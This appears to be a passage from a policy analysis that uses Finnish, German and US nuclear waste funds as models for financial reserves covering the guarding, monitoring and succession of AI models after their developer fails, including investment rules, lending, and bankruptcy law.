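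Taxpayers pay the damages through the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation for court awards against the government. In 2002 another appeals court ruled that the department could not use the Nuclear Waste Fund to compensate utilities for storing fuel at their plants, because such storage was not disposal. Congress has to vote before the government can spend the Nuclear Waste Fund on a repository, but payments from the Judgment Fund need no further vote.

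The American money became unavailable without anyone stealing or diverting it. The fund recorded it accurately and the law reserved it for waste, but spending it required a political decision every year. Finland's fund also lends to the government. In 2019 it held about 1,230 million euros of Finnish state bonds, around 45% of its assets, but it can sell those bonds to other investors. More importantly, a Finnish company that finishes some of its waste work gets its surplus back under a formula in the law, without a vote in parliament.

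If Congress created a fund for AI, it would need to approve the spending in advance, as it has for court awards. The regulator could then pay a successor operator for any work in a developer's approved plan. Congress could still audit the payments, but it could not stop the work by failing to pass a budget.

### A state fund, a private trust or a foundation

Another way to hold the money is in a trust, as private owners of American nuclear plants usually do with their savings for dismantling the plants, a separate cost from disposing of the fuel. A trustee, often a bank, legally owns the money but can use it only for the purpose in the trust agreement. Federal nuclear rules require these savings to be separate from the company's assets and outside its control. A utility may therefore have its dismantling money in a private trust, which can pay for the work without an act of Congress, and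 its old disposal fees in the Treasury.

A trust would be fairly easy to set up for an AI developer. The developer would pay its top-up charge to the trustee, and the trustee would release money only after the regulator had certified that somebody had done the work. The regulator would need the right to enforce the agreement, since a bankrupt developer might have nobody left to enforce it. The regulator should also approve the trustee, because a bank that hopes for more business from a developer may be reluctant to press it for a late payment.

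The main weakness of a trust is that it only holds money. A bank can pay a security company's invoices, but it cannot tell whether the company is guarding a model's weights properly. Someone else would have to find the successor operator and check its work.

Germany set up an independent public-law foundation in 2017 to finance the storage and disposal of its nuclear waste. The nuclear companies paid in about 24 billion euros, including a surcharge for risk, and the state took over responsibility for the work. The foundation only manages and pays out the money, but a similar foundation for AI could also employ engineers, keep the last copies of retired models and act as the successor operator.

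A foundation would solve the problem of finding someone to do the work at short notice, but storing the weights of several failed developers in one place would attract thieves, as well as governments that wanted to use the models. The foundation's managers would have a reason to keep models longer than necessary, since their jobs would depend on it. It would also be expensive to run before there were enough abandoned models to justify a permanent staff.

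A state fund is the easiest of the three to combine with public powers to compel payment, demand information and turn collateral into cash. It suits a country that, like Finland, is used to keeping funds outside its budget and leaving them alone. Given the history of the US Nuclear Waste Fund, a trust looks like the better start for American developers. A foundation could take over the trusts later if enough models needed looking after.

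Whichever form a government chose, each developer should have its own account. If developers shared one account, a company that deleted its old models promptly would help pay for one that kept dozens of them on poorly protected servers. If a developer failed before it had paid enough, collateral or a separate guarantee scheme would have to cover the shortfall, because the other developers' accounts could not be used.

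### Which country should hold the money

The power companies, their waste, the repository and the regulator are all in Finland, whereas an AI developer may have its headquarters in California, copies of its weights in data centres on three continents and customers almost everywhere.

The developer's home country has the strongest case for holding the reserve. Its government can usually put the most pressure on the company, its courts would probably handle a bankruptcy, and most of the engineers who know the models are likely to be there. Customers abroad would have to trust that government to look after them too.

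A national AI fund might put its own residents first. For example, it might pay to investigate a failed model's effects on hospitals at home and ignore the same fault in hospitals abroad. Iceland's government favoured its residents when the country's banks collapsed in 2008. It moved domestic deposits into new banks and kept them available, while British and Dutch customers of Icesave, an online brand of an Icelandic bank, had to rely on their own governments for compensation. A European court ruled in 2013 that Iceland had not broken its obligations under the deposit guarantee rules, and the failed bank's estate eventually repaid the money.

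Each country could instead require developers to fund a separate reserve before selling there. This would protect local users, but it could make developers pay several times for the same work. If ten countries each required the full 600 million dollars for the earlier hypothetical model, its developer would have to set aside 6 billion dollars, even though there is only one set of weights to guard.

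Dividing the work would be better. In that example, guarding the weights, keeping records and providing official supervision cost 8 million dollars a year, or 240 million over 30 years. The home country could hold that money. The other 360 million is for monitoring and handling incidents, which depend more on where people use the model. If a quarter of its use were in the EU, an EU reserve would hold 90 million dollars and the other markets would hold the rest. The shares would change with use, so regulators would have to exchange figures and recalculate the shares at each review.

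Holding all the money in a neutral country, such as Switzerland, might reassure governments that distrust one another. But a Swiss trustee could not force a Californian or Chinese company to make its next payment, so the countries where the company operates would still have to enforce payment.

### Would the charge be a fee or a tax?

A fee normally pays for a service the payer receives or a cost it causes, while a tax raises money for public purposes without giving the payer anything specific in return. The difference matters because constitutions and treaties usually have stricter rules for taxes.

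In its notes, the Finnish government treats the companies' yearly research charges as similar to taxes, and so concludes that the fund must return any unspent research money each year. The payments into the reserve are harder to classify, but they are more like a compulsory deposit than a tax, because the company keeps a holding in its own name and gets the money back as it does the work.

An AI developer's top-up charge would also be a kind of deposit if it covered only that developer's obligations and any surplus were refundable. A payment for public monitoring of an open-weight model would look more like a tax, because the developer would never get it back. A charge to cover the obligations of other developers that had failed would also look more like a tax.

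In the United States, a regulator could not impose either kind of charge without authority from Congress, but Congress would not have to fix the exact rate. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld, by six votes to three, a charge on telecommunications companies that subsidises service for poor and rural customers. The communications regulator sets the amount, and the court found that Congress had given it enough guidance to do so. A law on AI reserves would need to give similar guidance, such as a list of the obligations to cover and a rule that the charge must not exceed their estimated cost.

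In the EU, tax measures generally need the agreement of every member state. The EU adopted the AI Act mainly under its powers over the internal market, which allow decisions by majority but exclude tax provisions. The Digital Services Act, adopted under those same powers, already charges the largest online platforms a yearly fee for the cost of supervising them. Meta and TikTok challenged the fee, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled the decisions that set it because the European Commission had used the wrong type of legal act to establish the calculation method. The court objected to the procedure, so a supervision fee remains possible.

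A private trust would partly avoid the dispute, because a law requiring a developer to keep money in trust for its own obligations does not transfer that money to the government. Such a law is closer to the rules that make banks hold capital or drivers buy insurance. This is another reason to prefer trusts, at least for closed models.

### Could existing law or the pending bills support a fund?

The AI Act offers no basis for collecting a reserve. Regulators can demand documents and impose fines, but fines punish breaches and do not build up savings for planned work. The closest provision requires member states to keep a bankrupt developer's documents available. A member state might use it to charge developers for a small archive, but could hardly use it to charge them for guarding model weights or investigating incidents.

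The US Congress has three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI, but none is law yet. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a common structure in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange evaluations of advanced models and the government could block dangerous ones. The measures it describes do not include a reserve for work after release.

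Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would be the easiest to build on, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress could also require them to show a funded retirement plan before they get approval, much as Finland ties a new plant's first collateral to its operating licence. Congress should write this requirement into the bill, because developers would probably challenge a regulator that imposed it on its own.

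The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes further than MONITOR in other ways. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The evaluators might learn enough about a developer's operations to check its cost estimates. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, though this would not help if the developer had no assets to collect. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than some models stay in service.

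Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would be the hardest to adapt because it sets no binding federal safety standards. But a fund could use one feature of the original July 2026 version, its different requirements for developers of different sizes (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

That original version also aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. A state such as California could therefore require developers to keep a trust for their obligations, even if Congress passed one of these bills without a reserve. The state would have to limit the requirement to companies and activities within its jurisdiction, but several of the largest developers have their headquarters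 in California.

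## Investing the reserve and lending it back to the payers

Finland's nuclear waste fund can lend more than half of its money back to the companies that paid it in. The companies can borrow at modest interest rates, but one may fail while owing the fund hundreds of millions of euros. Germany's nuclear companies instead made a single payment in 2017, and the state accepted the risk that the money would run out.

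### How Finland divides the money

Under the Act that Finland's parliament passed in 2026, a company can borrow up to 60% of its fund target, minus its share of the fund's running costs, for three years at a time. If its target changes over those years, the limit is based on the lowest target. The company's shareholders can borrow any part of the limit that the company doesn't use. Borrowers pay a market reference rate plus a margin meant to preserve the fund's value, and they must provide collateral. The fund must check the collateral at least once a year and can demand more if the collateral is no longer sufficient.

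Besides the minimum of 20% available to the state, the fund must invest at least another 20% elsewhere. It has to spread this share over different investments and consider how safe, profitable and easy to sell they are. It cannot buy shares or bonds of companies in the nuclear energy business, except through investment funds that hold only a small amount of them.

Each company can use surplus money, cash or collateral to build its 3% buffer against investment losses. When markets are unusually unstable, the fund can demand collateral worth another 2% within a month.

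Larger losses trigger further demands for collateral. Suppose a company has a target of 1,000 million euros and a buffer of 30 million, and its holding falls to 940 million in May. Because the holding is more than 5% below the target, the company has a month to bring the total back to 1,000 million. The buffer counts towards this total, so the company needs 30 million of new collateral. A stricter test applies at the end of each quarter, when the holding can be no more than 3% below the target. If the holding is still 940 million at the end of June, the company has to restore both the target and the buffer, which takes 60 million of new collateral in all.

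These rules work well if share prices fall while the company is healthy, but they are much weaker if the company is also in trouble, because it may have nothing left to pledge.

### Why Finland lends to the companies

The fund's founders first intended to deposit all the money with the Bank of Finland. Politicians instead gave the companies the right to borrow up to 75% of their holdings, according to *Valtion ydinjätehuoltorahaston sijoitustoiminnan kehittäminen* (Liukko, Mäkipää and Kumpula, 2019), the final report of a working group on the fund's investments. The government reasoned that because a company had to keep its holding large enough whatever happened to prices, it should have the chance to protect the money from inflation by investing it in its own business.

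Lending the reserve back to the companies that paid into it was less unusual in the 1980s than it sounds today. Finland regulated its financial markets tightly, companies depended heavily on banks, and Finnish pension companies also lent money back to businesses. A compulsory reserve would have taken scarce capital out of the power industry, so lending most of it back presumably made the charge easier for the companies to accept.

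The loans were also cheap. From 1999 to 2010, borrowers paid 0.15 percentage points less than the 12-month Euribor, a benchmark for lending between banks in the euro area. In the decade to the end of 2016, the companies or their shareholders borrowed the full 75%. They borrowed less after that because market interest rates had fallen and the fund's loans were no longer a bargain.

In 2019 Fortum borrowed about 885 million euros from the fund, or 75% of its holding, and TVO borrowed about 591 million, or 39%. These figures come from *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laiksi ydinenergialain sekä Finanssivalvonnasta annetun lain 4 §:n*, the Finnish government's May 2020 draft bill to reform the fund. The loans earned the fund about 7.7 million euros in interest that year, or roughly 0.5%. Its government bonds earned 18.7 million, or about 1.5%, although the fund had less money in them.

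A low interest rate favors companies that borrow heavily from the fund. The companies share the fund's profits in proportion to their holdings, so when one borrows at less than the fund could earn elsewhere, those that borrow little bear part of the lost profit.

The old argument about scarce capital has become much weaker. Liukko and colleagues found that the companies now had so many other sources of finance that they didn't particularly need the fund's loans. The working group wanted to keep the right to borrow anyway, because it might be valuable in a financial crisis and nobody can predict what markets will be like in the 2120s. It also argued that past loans had strengthened the companies and so made them better able to meet their waste obligations.

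### When the fund and its debtor fail together

The fund refuses mortgages on nuclear plants as collateral, because an accident or technical fault that permanently stopped a borrower's reactors could make the plant worthless just as the borrower stopped paying. It has instead accepted shares in hydropower companies, bank guarantees and promissory notes from the borrower's owners. If a borrower passes the money on to its owners, the fund in effect relies on their businesses, which may include paper mills or municipal utilities.

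This is reasonable protection, but it depends on valuing the collateral correctly. Companies that sell electricity to their owners at cost make little profit, so their accounts are a poor guide to what they are worth. The fund has therefore had outside experts estimate their future earnings. In the years before 2014, VTT made most of those estimates, though it pays into the fund itself.

Liukko and colleagues acknowledge that if a company's ability to pay for its waste came into doubt, the businesses behind its loan collateral might be losing value too, for instance because they had taken on more debt. The working group saw this risk as a reason to limit the loans.

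Finnish law puts stricter limits on the fund that protects bank deposits than on the nuclear waste fund. The deposit fund cannot invest in the shares or securities of the banks that pay into it, because a banking crisis would reduce the value of those investments just as depositors needed the money. The nuclear waste fund cannot buy a nuclear company's bonds either, but it can lend the same company 60% of its target. The main justification for the difference is that the loans are backed by collateral.

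The working group left this risk out when it tested how large the buffer should be. Its simulations assumed that the 60% lent to companies would earn a fixed 0.5% with no risk of loss. With another 12% in global shares and the rest in euro-area government bonds, there was a 5% chance of losing more than about 2.8%. Increasing the allocation to shares to 20% raised the 2.8% figure to about 5%. The group cited these results among its reasons for suggesting a 3% buffer with the option of another 2%.

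A single bad loan could use up such a buffer. If Fortum had defaulted on its 885 million euros in 2019 and the collateral had covered only 90% of the debt, the fund would have lost about 88 million euros, more than 3% of the 2,723 million it held for all the companies.

If the state has to take over a company's waste, the Act requires the fund to call in the company's loan. The company then has a month to repay whatever part of the loan the state needs for the work. A company that could no longer look after its waste would probably struggle to find several hundred million euros in a month, so the fund would have to rely on the collateral.

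### Why the limit fell from 75% to 60%

Finland lowered the limit on loans mainly to earn more from the fund's investments. Under the old rules, the state could borrow whatever the companies did not, so loans could take up the entire reserve. The companies and the state also decided every year how much to borrow, so the fund had to keep the rest in assets it could sell quickly, which in practice were Finnish government bonds.

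Those bonds had done fairly well while interest rates were falling, returning an average of 2.8% a year from 2009 to 2018. The Swedish fund, which took more risk, returned about 3.8%. By 2019, however, the prospects were poor, and the working group feared that the reserve would lose value if rates stayed negative or well below inflation.

It also thought the fund could take more risk because the work lasts so long. Even if Olkiluoto's two older reactors stopped suddenly, the companies could keep the fuel in temporary storage and spread the work into the early 2050s, so the fund would not have to sell all its investments at once.

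The group considered letting companies borrow half or two-thirds of the money, or restricting loans to times of crisis. It also considered charging more for the loans, but the fund would then have had to guess each year how much the companies would borrow. The members, who included power company representatives, unanimously backed the general direction of the reform. The changes they highlighted included a 60% limit on borrowing, loans of up to three years and a requirement to put at least 20% into government bonds.

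Parliament adopted most of this in a 2021 amendment, *Laki ydinenergialain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2021), and its investment rules applied from January 2022. The 2026 Act keeps the same basic division, but the fund must now check every three years, instead of every year, that it meets the minimum shares.

The lower limit was a smaller change than it appears. Based on their holdings at the end of 2019, Fortum and TVO could have borrowed about 2.0 billion euros under the old limit and 1.6 billion under the new one. Together they had borrowed about 1.5 billion, which was already below the new limit, though Fortum would have had to repay some of its loan.

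There are good objections to the reform. The companies gain most from higher returns, through smaller charges or larger refunds, while the state has to pay if both the investments and the companies fail. The extra collateral reduces that risk, but the fund is most likely to ask for it in a market crash, when banks may be reluctant to provide guarantees. The 60% limit still allows most of the reserve to depend on the payers' own finances.

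### Germany's one-off payment

KENFO, a German foundation, has held the nuclear companies' money since 2017. The companies paid in 24.1 billion euros, including a risk premium of 6.2 billion, about 35% on top of the other 17.9 billion. In return, they no longer had to pay if managing the waste cost more than expected, though they remained responsible for dismantling their plants.

Germany's arrangement has an advantage over Finland's. The German state collected the money while the companies could still pay, so the fund would not be affected if one of them went bankrupt in 2050. But if the fund runs short, the state cannot charge the companies more.

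KENFO depends on its investments. It aims to earn 3.7% a year and follows the investment rules for insurers, which emphasise security, profitability and holding enough assets that it can sell quickly. At the end of 2023, shares were its largest type of investment. It plans to increase harder-to-sell assets, such as private companies and infrastructure, to 30% of its investments by 2028.

The original plan assumed that the last waste containers would be in a finished repository by 2080. German law set a target of 2031 for choosing the site, but the company responsible for finding it said in 2022 that this would take until between 2046 and 2068. A 2024 report for the federal regulator put the date at 2074. Each year of delay adds spending on guards, maintenance and, eventually, replacement containers.

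### How much KENFO may need

Awawda and Wimmers (2024), in *A Scenario-Based Assessment of the German Nuclear Waste Fund KENFO's Long-Term Funding*, calculated whether the fund could pay for such delays. Their model starts with 21.41 billion euros and updates the balance each year:

balance at the end of the year = previous balance × (1 + return) − the year's costs

At a return of 3.7%, the fund earns about 0.8 billion euros in the first year, so it shrinks if that year's waste work costs more. The model requires the fund to hold enough easily sold assets to pay each year's bills. A computer search finds the lowest return that makes the money last until the work ends, or the smallest starting balance that would be enough at 3.7%.

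The study used seven scenarios. In the last three, Germany first moves the waste to a central storage site, which adds costs and delays the end of the work.

| Year Germany chooses the site | End of disposal work | Return needed each year | Extra money needed at the end of 2024, at a 3.7% return (billion euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 2080 | 5.56% | 11.25 |
| 2046 | 2095 | 5.95% | 17.79 |
| 2057 | 2106 | 6.24% | 23.60 |
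| 2068 | 2118 | 6.34% | 28.43 |
| 2070, with central storage | 2120 | 6.63% | 31.07 |
| Not fixed, with central storage | 2154 | 5.67% | 23.58 |
| Not fixed, with central storage | 2180 | 5.54% | 24.61 |

KENFO would run short even if Germany kept to the original timetable. It would need about 50% more than its present balance, which already includes the risk premium. In the worst scenario, it would need almost 150% more.

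The result depends heavily on how fast costs rise. Awawda and Wimmers assumed general inflation of 1.72% a year and a further 1.97% because nuclear costs tend to rise faster than other prices. Together these raise the cost of the work by about 3.7% a year, almost the same as KENFO's target return. The fund's investments would then grow barely faster than its costs, so it would need nearly the full price of the remaining work in today's money. Finland does not discount its companies' liabilities and asks them for roughly that amount.

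The two longest scenarios need less extra money than the one ending in 2120. The study suggests this is because a long delay gives the fund more time to earn returns before the largest bills are due. But returns and costs grow at almost the same rate, so waiting should help only a little, and the difference may come more from how the scenarios spread their costs.

The model does not estimate how likely a shortfall is. It assumes the same return every year, but real markets fluctuate, and heavy losses early on would do more damage because KENFO would have to sell assets at low prices to pay its bills. The cost data come mainly from a 2015 study based on the nuclear companies' own figures, and Awawda and Wimmers call for a new one. Some of their numbers also vary slightly between passages, with inflation given as 1.60% in the notes to their results and the smallest shortfall as 11.54 billion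 euros in one passage. None of this would close a gap of more than 11 billion euros, but a different assumption about nuclear costs might.

Awawda and Wimmers prefer the Swiss approach, in which the fund reviews the costs every five years and adjusts what the operators pay. The Swiss state has to pay only after the fund has run out of money and all the operators have gone bankrupt. This resembles the Finnish top-up, except that surviving operators are also liable for those that fail.

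A one-off payment would appeal to AI developers, who could end their responsibility for an old model, and to governments that doubt the developers will last. But it could easily be set too low. For the hypothetical model with remaining obligations of 600 million dollars, a premium at the German rate would add about 208 million. If the cost then rose to 1.1 billion, the same proportional increase as in Britain's reactor estimate, the public would have to pay about 300 million. A single payment makes more sense for open-weight models, because the fund would pay for a fixed period of monitoring, which limits the cost.

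### Should an AI fund lend to developers?

AI developers would have good reasons to want the Finnish arrangement. Many spend heavily on chips and data centres, so a rule that took 600 million dollars out of the business would be much easier to accept if the fund immediately lent 360 million back. The loan might also help a developer survive a difficult year and pay for its own obligations.

Finding suitable collateral would be harder than in Finland. Finland bans borrowers from pledging nuclear plants, and an AI fund with an equivalent rule would have to refuse model weights, AI chips, specialised data centres and shares in other AI companies. All of these could lose much of their value in the same downturn that ruined the borrower. A young developer may own little else. A large technology company could pledge assets unrelated to AI, such as office buildings, but it could also borrow cheaply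 from a bank, so it would have little need for the fund's money.

A bank guarantee would solve the collateral problem, since the bank would have to repay the loan if the developer could not. But the bank would charge for the risk, and for a financially weak developer the fee might be more than it saved by borrowing cheaply from the fund. If the fund lent to that developer without a guarantee, it would be taking on a risk that banks would cover only for a high fee.

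Finland's three-year loans would also be too long for an AI reserve, because a successor operator would need the money quickly. Spent fuel can stay in storage for decades while the state sells the collateral, but somebody has to guard a developer's model weights from the day it fails.

### What happens if AI shares fall too

An AI fund could lose money in the same way without lending to anyone, by investing in the industry it covers. Shares in AI developers and chip makers would probably fall just as developers began to fail. A ban modeled on Finland's ban on nuclear shares would be a start, but the exception for investment funds would need tightening. Chip makers and large technology companies are a big part of most global index funds, whereas nuclear companies are a tiny part of the world's stock markets.

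The fund needs its investments to hold their value in a slump, when developers may be unable to pay. AI shares would rise in a boom, which would help if engineers' pay and the price of computing power also rose and made the fund's work more expensive. But with a yearly top-up, developers can cover those higher costs out of their own income during the boom.

The table compares three ways of investing the invented reserve of 600 million dollars. In the second and third cases, the fund has lent 60% of the reserve, or 360 million dollars, to the developer, which then fails. The collateral is worth half the loan. In the third case, the fund has also put 120 million dollars into AI and chip shares, which fall by half. All other investments keep their value, and the work costs 20 million dollars a year.

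| How the fund invested the 600 million dollars | Lost (million dollars) | Left (million dollars) | Years of work it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| All in short-term government bonds | 0 | 600 | 30 |
| 360 million lent to the developer | 180 | 420 | 21 |
| 360 million lent to the developer, 120 million in AI and chip shares | 240 | 360 | 18 |

A 3% buffer would add only 18 million dollars, a tenth of the fund's loss on the loan. To stay protected if the collateral lost half its value, the fund would have to require 720 million dollars of collateral at the start. A developer with that much to pledge could probably borrow elsewhere.

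Somebody would have to make up the missing 180 million. If the fund shared the loss among all its members, as Finland's does, other developers would have to pay more during the same slump, and some might fail as a result. If the loss stayed in the failed developer's account, the successor operator would run out of money nine years early unless the government or a guarantee scheme paid the rest.

An AI fund also has less to gain from risky investments than KENFO, because most of its work would end within about ten years. In the earlier ten-year example, earning 4% above inflation instead of 2% would reduce the money needed at the start from about $180 million to about $162 million. That saving is not worth a serious chance of losing a third of the reserve.

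The safest choice for an AI fund would be government bonds that mature when the planned bills fall due, with no loans to developers and no AI or chip shares. The small account that has to last for decades could also hold a mix of other investments that don't depend heavily on AI. The fund could ease the burden of the charge more safely than by lending, for example by crediting investment profits to each developer's account or accepting developers' existing government bonds in place of cash.

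## What happens when a developer fails

Finland's nuclear waste fund exists in case a company cannot finish its waste work, and Finnish law sets out what happens then. AI developers appear to have no equivalent. If one failed today, its models would probably be put up for sale, and some of its duties might end with the company.

### How Finland takes over a company's waste

Finland's old law, the *Nuclear Energy Act* (1987), published in English by the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, applies until the end of 2026. If a company either falls far behind its waste schedule or breaks the authorities' rules, and its conduct as a whole gives good reason to conclude that it cannot do the work, the government must order it to hand over the waste to the state or to a Finnish company under state control.

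The government can also take the waste from a company that has ignored an order to pay into the fund or provide collateral, unless the transfer would leave the state worse off financially. This exception presumably stops a company from getting rid of its waste by refusing to pay for it.

Under section 374 of the Act that Finland's parliament passed in 2026, the government may take over a company's nuclear waste but no longer has to. It can do so only after the company has disobeyed an order to carry out its waste duties. The state then becomes responsible for the work, but the company still owes the cost.

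Bankruptcy alone does not start this procedure. The old Act lists it as a possible reason for cancelling a licence, so a bankrupt company that continued to manage its waste could in principle keep it.

Once the government has decided on a takeover, the economy ministry confirms the liability for the transferred waste, and separately for any waste that stays with the company. The fund then sets aside a matching part of the company's holding:

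amount set aside = fund holding × liability for the transferred waste / total liability

Suppose a company has a total liability of 1,000 million euros and holds 950 million in the fund. The state takes over waste that will cost 600 million. The fund sets aside 95 percent of that cost, or 570 million, and the company has three months to pay the missing 30 million. If it does not, the ministry can turn the company's collateral into cash. The fund also calls in the company's loan, to the extent that the state needs the money.

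The company then has to pay more, because the amount set aside must reach 125% of the liability, or 750 million euros in this example. The margin under the old Act was at most 10%. The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle ydinenergialaiksi ja siihen liittyviksi laeiksi*, the bill behind the new Act, explains that the margin is higher because costs rise considerably when the state has to buy waste services.

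The state may be unable to collect the full 25% margin, because before a takeover an established company's holding and collateral come to only 110% of its liability. If the state took over all the waste of a company with a liability of 1,000 million euros, it would have about 1,100 million, plus a claim for another 150 million against a company that might be bankrupt. The claim is worth most when the company has neglected its waste but still has money. If an AI regulator expected a takeover to add 25% to the cost, it should collect that 25% while the developer can still pay.

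After a takeover, the fund can only invest the set-aside money in Finnish government bonds or move it to the treasury. It cannot lend the money back to the company. The ministry reconfirms the liability every year, since the cost may not be clear at first.

When the state has paid for all the work, the fund returns any remaining money to the company. The Finnish Government is unclear about earlier refunds. In one place it writes that they would not be justified, but elsewhere it describes yearly refunds of anything above the required 125%. For AI, it would be safer to refund nothing until the work is finished, because the work could last much longer than expected.

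Finland appears never to have used this procedure. The few organisations that have paid into the fund are still responsible for their own waste, so nobody knows how well the rules would work in practice.

A failure in the Finnish mining industry gives some idea of what could happen when an AI developer fails. The company running the Talvivaara nickel mine went bankrupt in 2014, two years after a serious leak of polluted water. Somebody had to keep treating the water, so the state helped to pay for running the site, and a new state-owned company, Terrafame, took over the mine in 2015. The state put hundreds of millions of euros into it. Unlike a repository full of spent fuel, a working mine can earn some of that back.

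### Paying for supervision after closure

Finland also reserves money for the state to supervise a repository after it closes. The operator's fund target must include the reasonable cost of this supervision. The money builds up in equal instalments, at the latest during the last ten years the repository is expected to operate. If supervision were expected to cost 50 million euros, for example, the operator could add 5 million a year for ten years.

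When the nuclear safety regulator confirms that the repository is permanently closed, the fund moves this money to a separate account for the state. The state does not take responsibility for the site until it has received the money. The old Act requires a lump sum at the end, which is riskier because the operator may by then have had no income for years.

Supervising Onkalo should not cost much, because a closed repository must not depend on long-term monitoring for its safety. Shallow repositories for very low-level waste need more attention. Somebody may have to clear vegetation from them, for example, and the Finnish Government considers 200 years a realistic period for such maintenance. The state may also have to make sure nobody drills a heat well into a closed site.

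An operator that failed before the last ten years might have paid nothing towards supervision. An AI fund could avoid this gap by collecting the cost of inspections from the start. In the earlier example, that would be 1 million dollars of the 20 million needed each year.

### How likely is an AI developer to fail?

Anthropic does not look close to failure. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price. This valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, Associated Press via ABC News, 2026). The IPO and a private share sale together raised about $119.5 billion before expenses (*Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, EconoTimes, 2026). The hypothetical $600 million reserve would take about 0.5% of that.

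But a company cannot pay guards with its stock market value, which can also change quickly. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic was worth $2.01 trillion when trading opened and $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week. By 4 December the shares had recovered to about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. Investors were betting on future profits, since the company had billions of dollars in losses (Information Age, *Anthropic hits $3 trillion on IPO debut*, 2026).

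Other AI shares did badly in the autumn. Technology stocks had their worst day in a year on 5 November, and Reuters reported that investors worried about how companies would finance their AI spending and whether it would pay off. OpenAI, which is still privately owned, reduced the valuation it was seeking to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes.

A company that loses money has to keep selling shares or borrowing to pay its bills. A fall in share prices does not bankrupt it by itself, but is more dangerous for it than for a profitable company. The best time to collect a reserve is therefore when investors are enthusiastic, even though it seems least necessary then.

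Smaller developers are much more likely to fail. About half of new American businesses close within five years, and AI companies have unusually high costs. In 2024, new investors rescued Stability AI, the British company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Builder.ai, a London company that used AI to help customers build apps, became insolvent in 2025 despite Microsoft's backing.

A developer can also lose the ability to look after its models without going bankrupt. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its staff. It reportedly paid about 650 million dollars, mainly for a licence to Inflection's models. Inflection continued as a company, but without most of the people who had built those models. When a developer loses this many staff, a regulator should check whether it can still do its remaining work.

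Even a small yearly risk of failure adds up. A developer with a 2% chance of failing each year has about an 18% chance of failing within ten years (1 − 0.98^10) and about a 45% chance within 30 years. If the yearly chance is 10%, the ten-year chance is about 65%. These yearly rates are invented, and AI developers have not existed long enough for anyone to estimate the real ones with much confidence.

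### What bankruptcy does to a model

A bankruptcy trustee's main job is to raise as much money as possible for the creditors. *The New Distressed Asset*, an article by the American law firm Spencer Fane, suggests that a trained model may be a failed AI company's most valuable asset. Building a specialised model can cost tens of millions of dollars. Internal messages, code repositories and customer service logs can be valuable too, because other developers want them as training data.

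Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code allows a bankrupt developer or its trustee to sell the developer's assets, including model weights, free of many earlier claims. The highest bidder may not be the best at guarding the weights. It might want to remove the model's safeguards or use the model to help train its own. The US government can block a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but bankruptcy law does not generally require an American buyer to show that it can keep the weights secure.

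Customers' privacy gets somewhat more protection. If a company wants to sell personal data in a way that conflicts with its privacy policy, the court may appoint a privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman cannot veto the sale, but the court must consider the ombudsman's report. Spencer Fane points out that Congress had much simpler sales in mind, such as a shop selling its customers' email addresses.

The genetic testing company 23andMe went through such a sale in 2025, when it had about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron bid $256 million for most of the business. A nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, then won by bidding $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policies. It got the data only because it could outbid a drug company. A public custodian for AI weights would also have to outbid other buyers unless the law kept the weights out of the auction.

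Whoever takes over a model also takes on legal risks. Companies that licensed training data to the developer may try to end those licences when it goes bankrupt, and Spencer Fane notes that courts have not decided whether the model could still be used if they did. A sale order would not protect a buyer from copyright claims over its own later use of the model. A successor operator might face similar claims just for running a model to investigate an accident, so an AI law should protect it from claims over that use.

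When a developer goes bankrupt, its public duties can be lost more easily than its valuable assets. A bankrupt American company can reject contracts that cost more than they bring in, so customers who were promised six months' notice before a shutdown might get only a claim for damages. A trustee can also abandon property that burdens the estate, and would have an obvious reason to switch off a monitoring system that brings in no revenue.

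The US Supreme Court limited this power in 1986, in a case about a bankrupt company that processed waste oil. The trustee had abandoned a contaminated site in New York, withdrawn its guards and shut down its fire-suppression system. New York spent about $2.5 million cleaning it up. The court ruled, by five votes to four, that a trustee cannot abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect the public from identified hazards.

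A government could make a similar argument about unguarded weights, but it would first need a law that identified them as a hazard. Lower courts have often interpreted the ruling narrowly. Even if the government won, an estate with no money could not pay the guards.

In 2019, Canada's Supreme Court ruled that the trustee of Redwater, a bankrupt oil and gas company, had to use the company's remaining assets to deal with its old wells before paying creditors. An AI law could give the same priority to guarding a failed developer's model weights. Lenders would then have a reason to check a developer's obligations before lending. The rule would not help if the developer had nothing left.

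### What users lost when earlier products were abandoned

Second Sight's retinal implants gave some blind people limited vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sent images to a processor worn on the body, which sent signals to electrodes on the retina. More than 350 people worldwide received the company's implants. The Argus II implant cost about $150,000, excluding surgery. Second Sight stopped making the device in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020, when it was running out of money.

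The users could no longer get repairs, replacement parts or the upgrades they had hoped for. Some also had trouble getting medical scans, because their doctors could not get technical advice about the implant. Users and doctors shared spare parts. Second Sight merged with another company in 2022, but the merged company focused on other products.

Embodied sold Moxie, a $799 talking robot for children that relied on language models running on remote servers. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing because an investor had pulled out, and that the robots would probably stop working. It gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children.

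Embodied then released software called OpenMoxie, which lets owners run the robot from a computer at home. It kept the robots working for owners who had the technical skill to set it up and were willing to pay for access to a language model. This was possible because some staff were still there to publish the software and update the robots before the servers went down. If Embodied had closed overnight, owners would have had much less chance of keeping their robots working.

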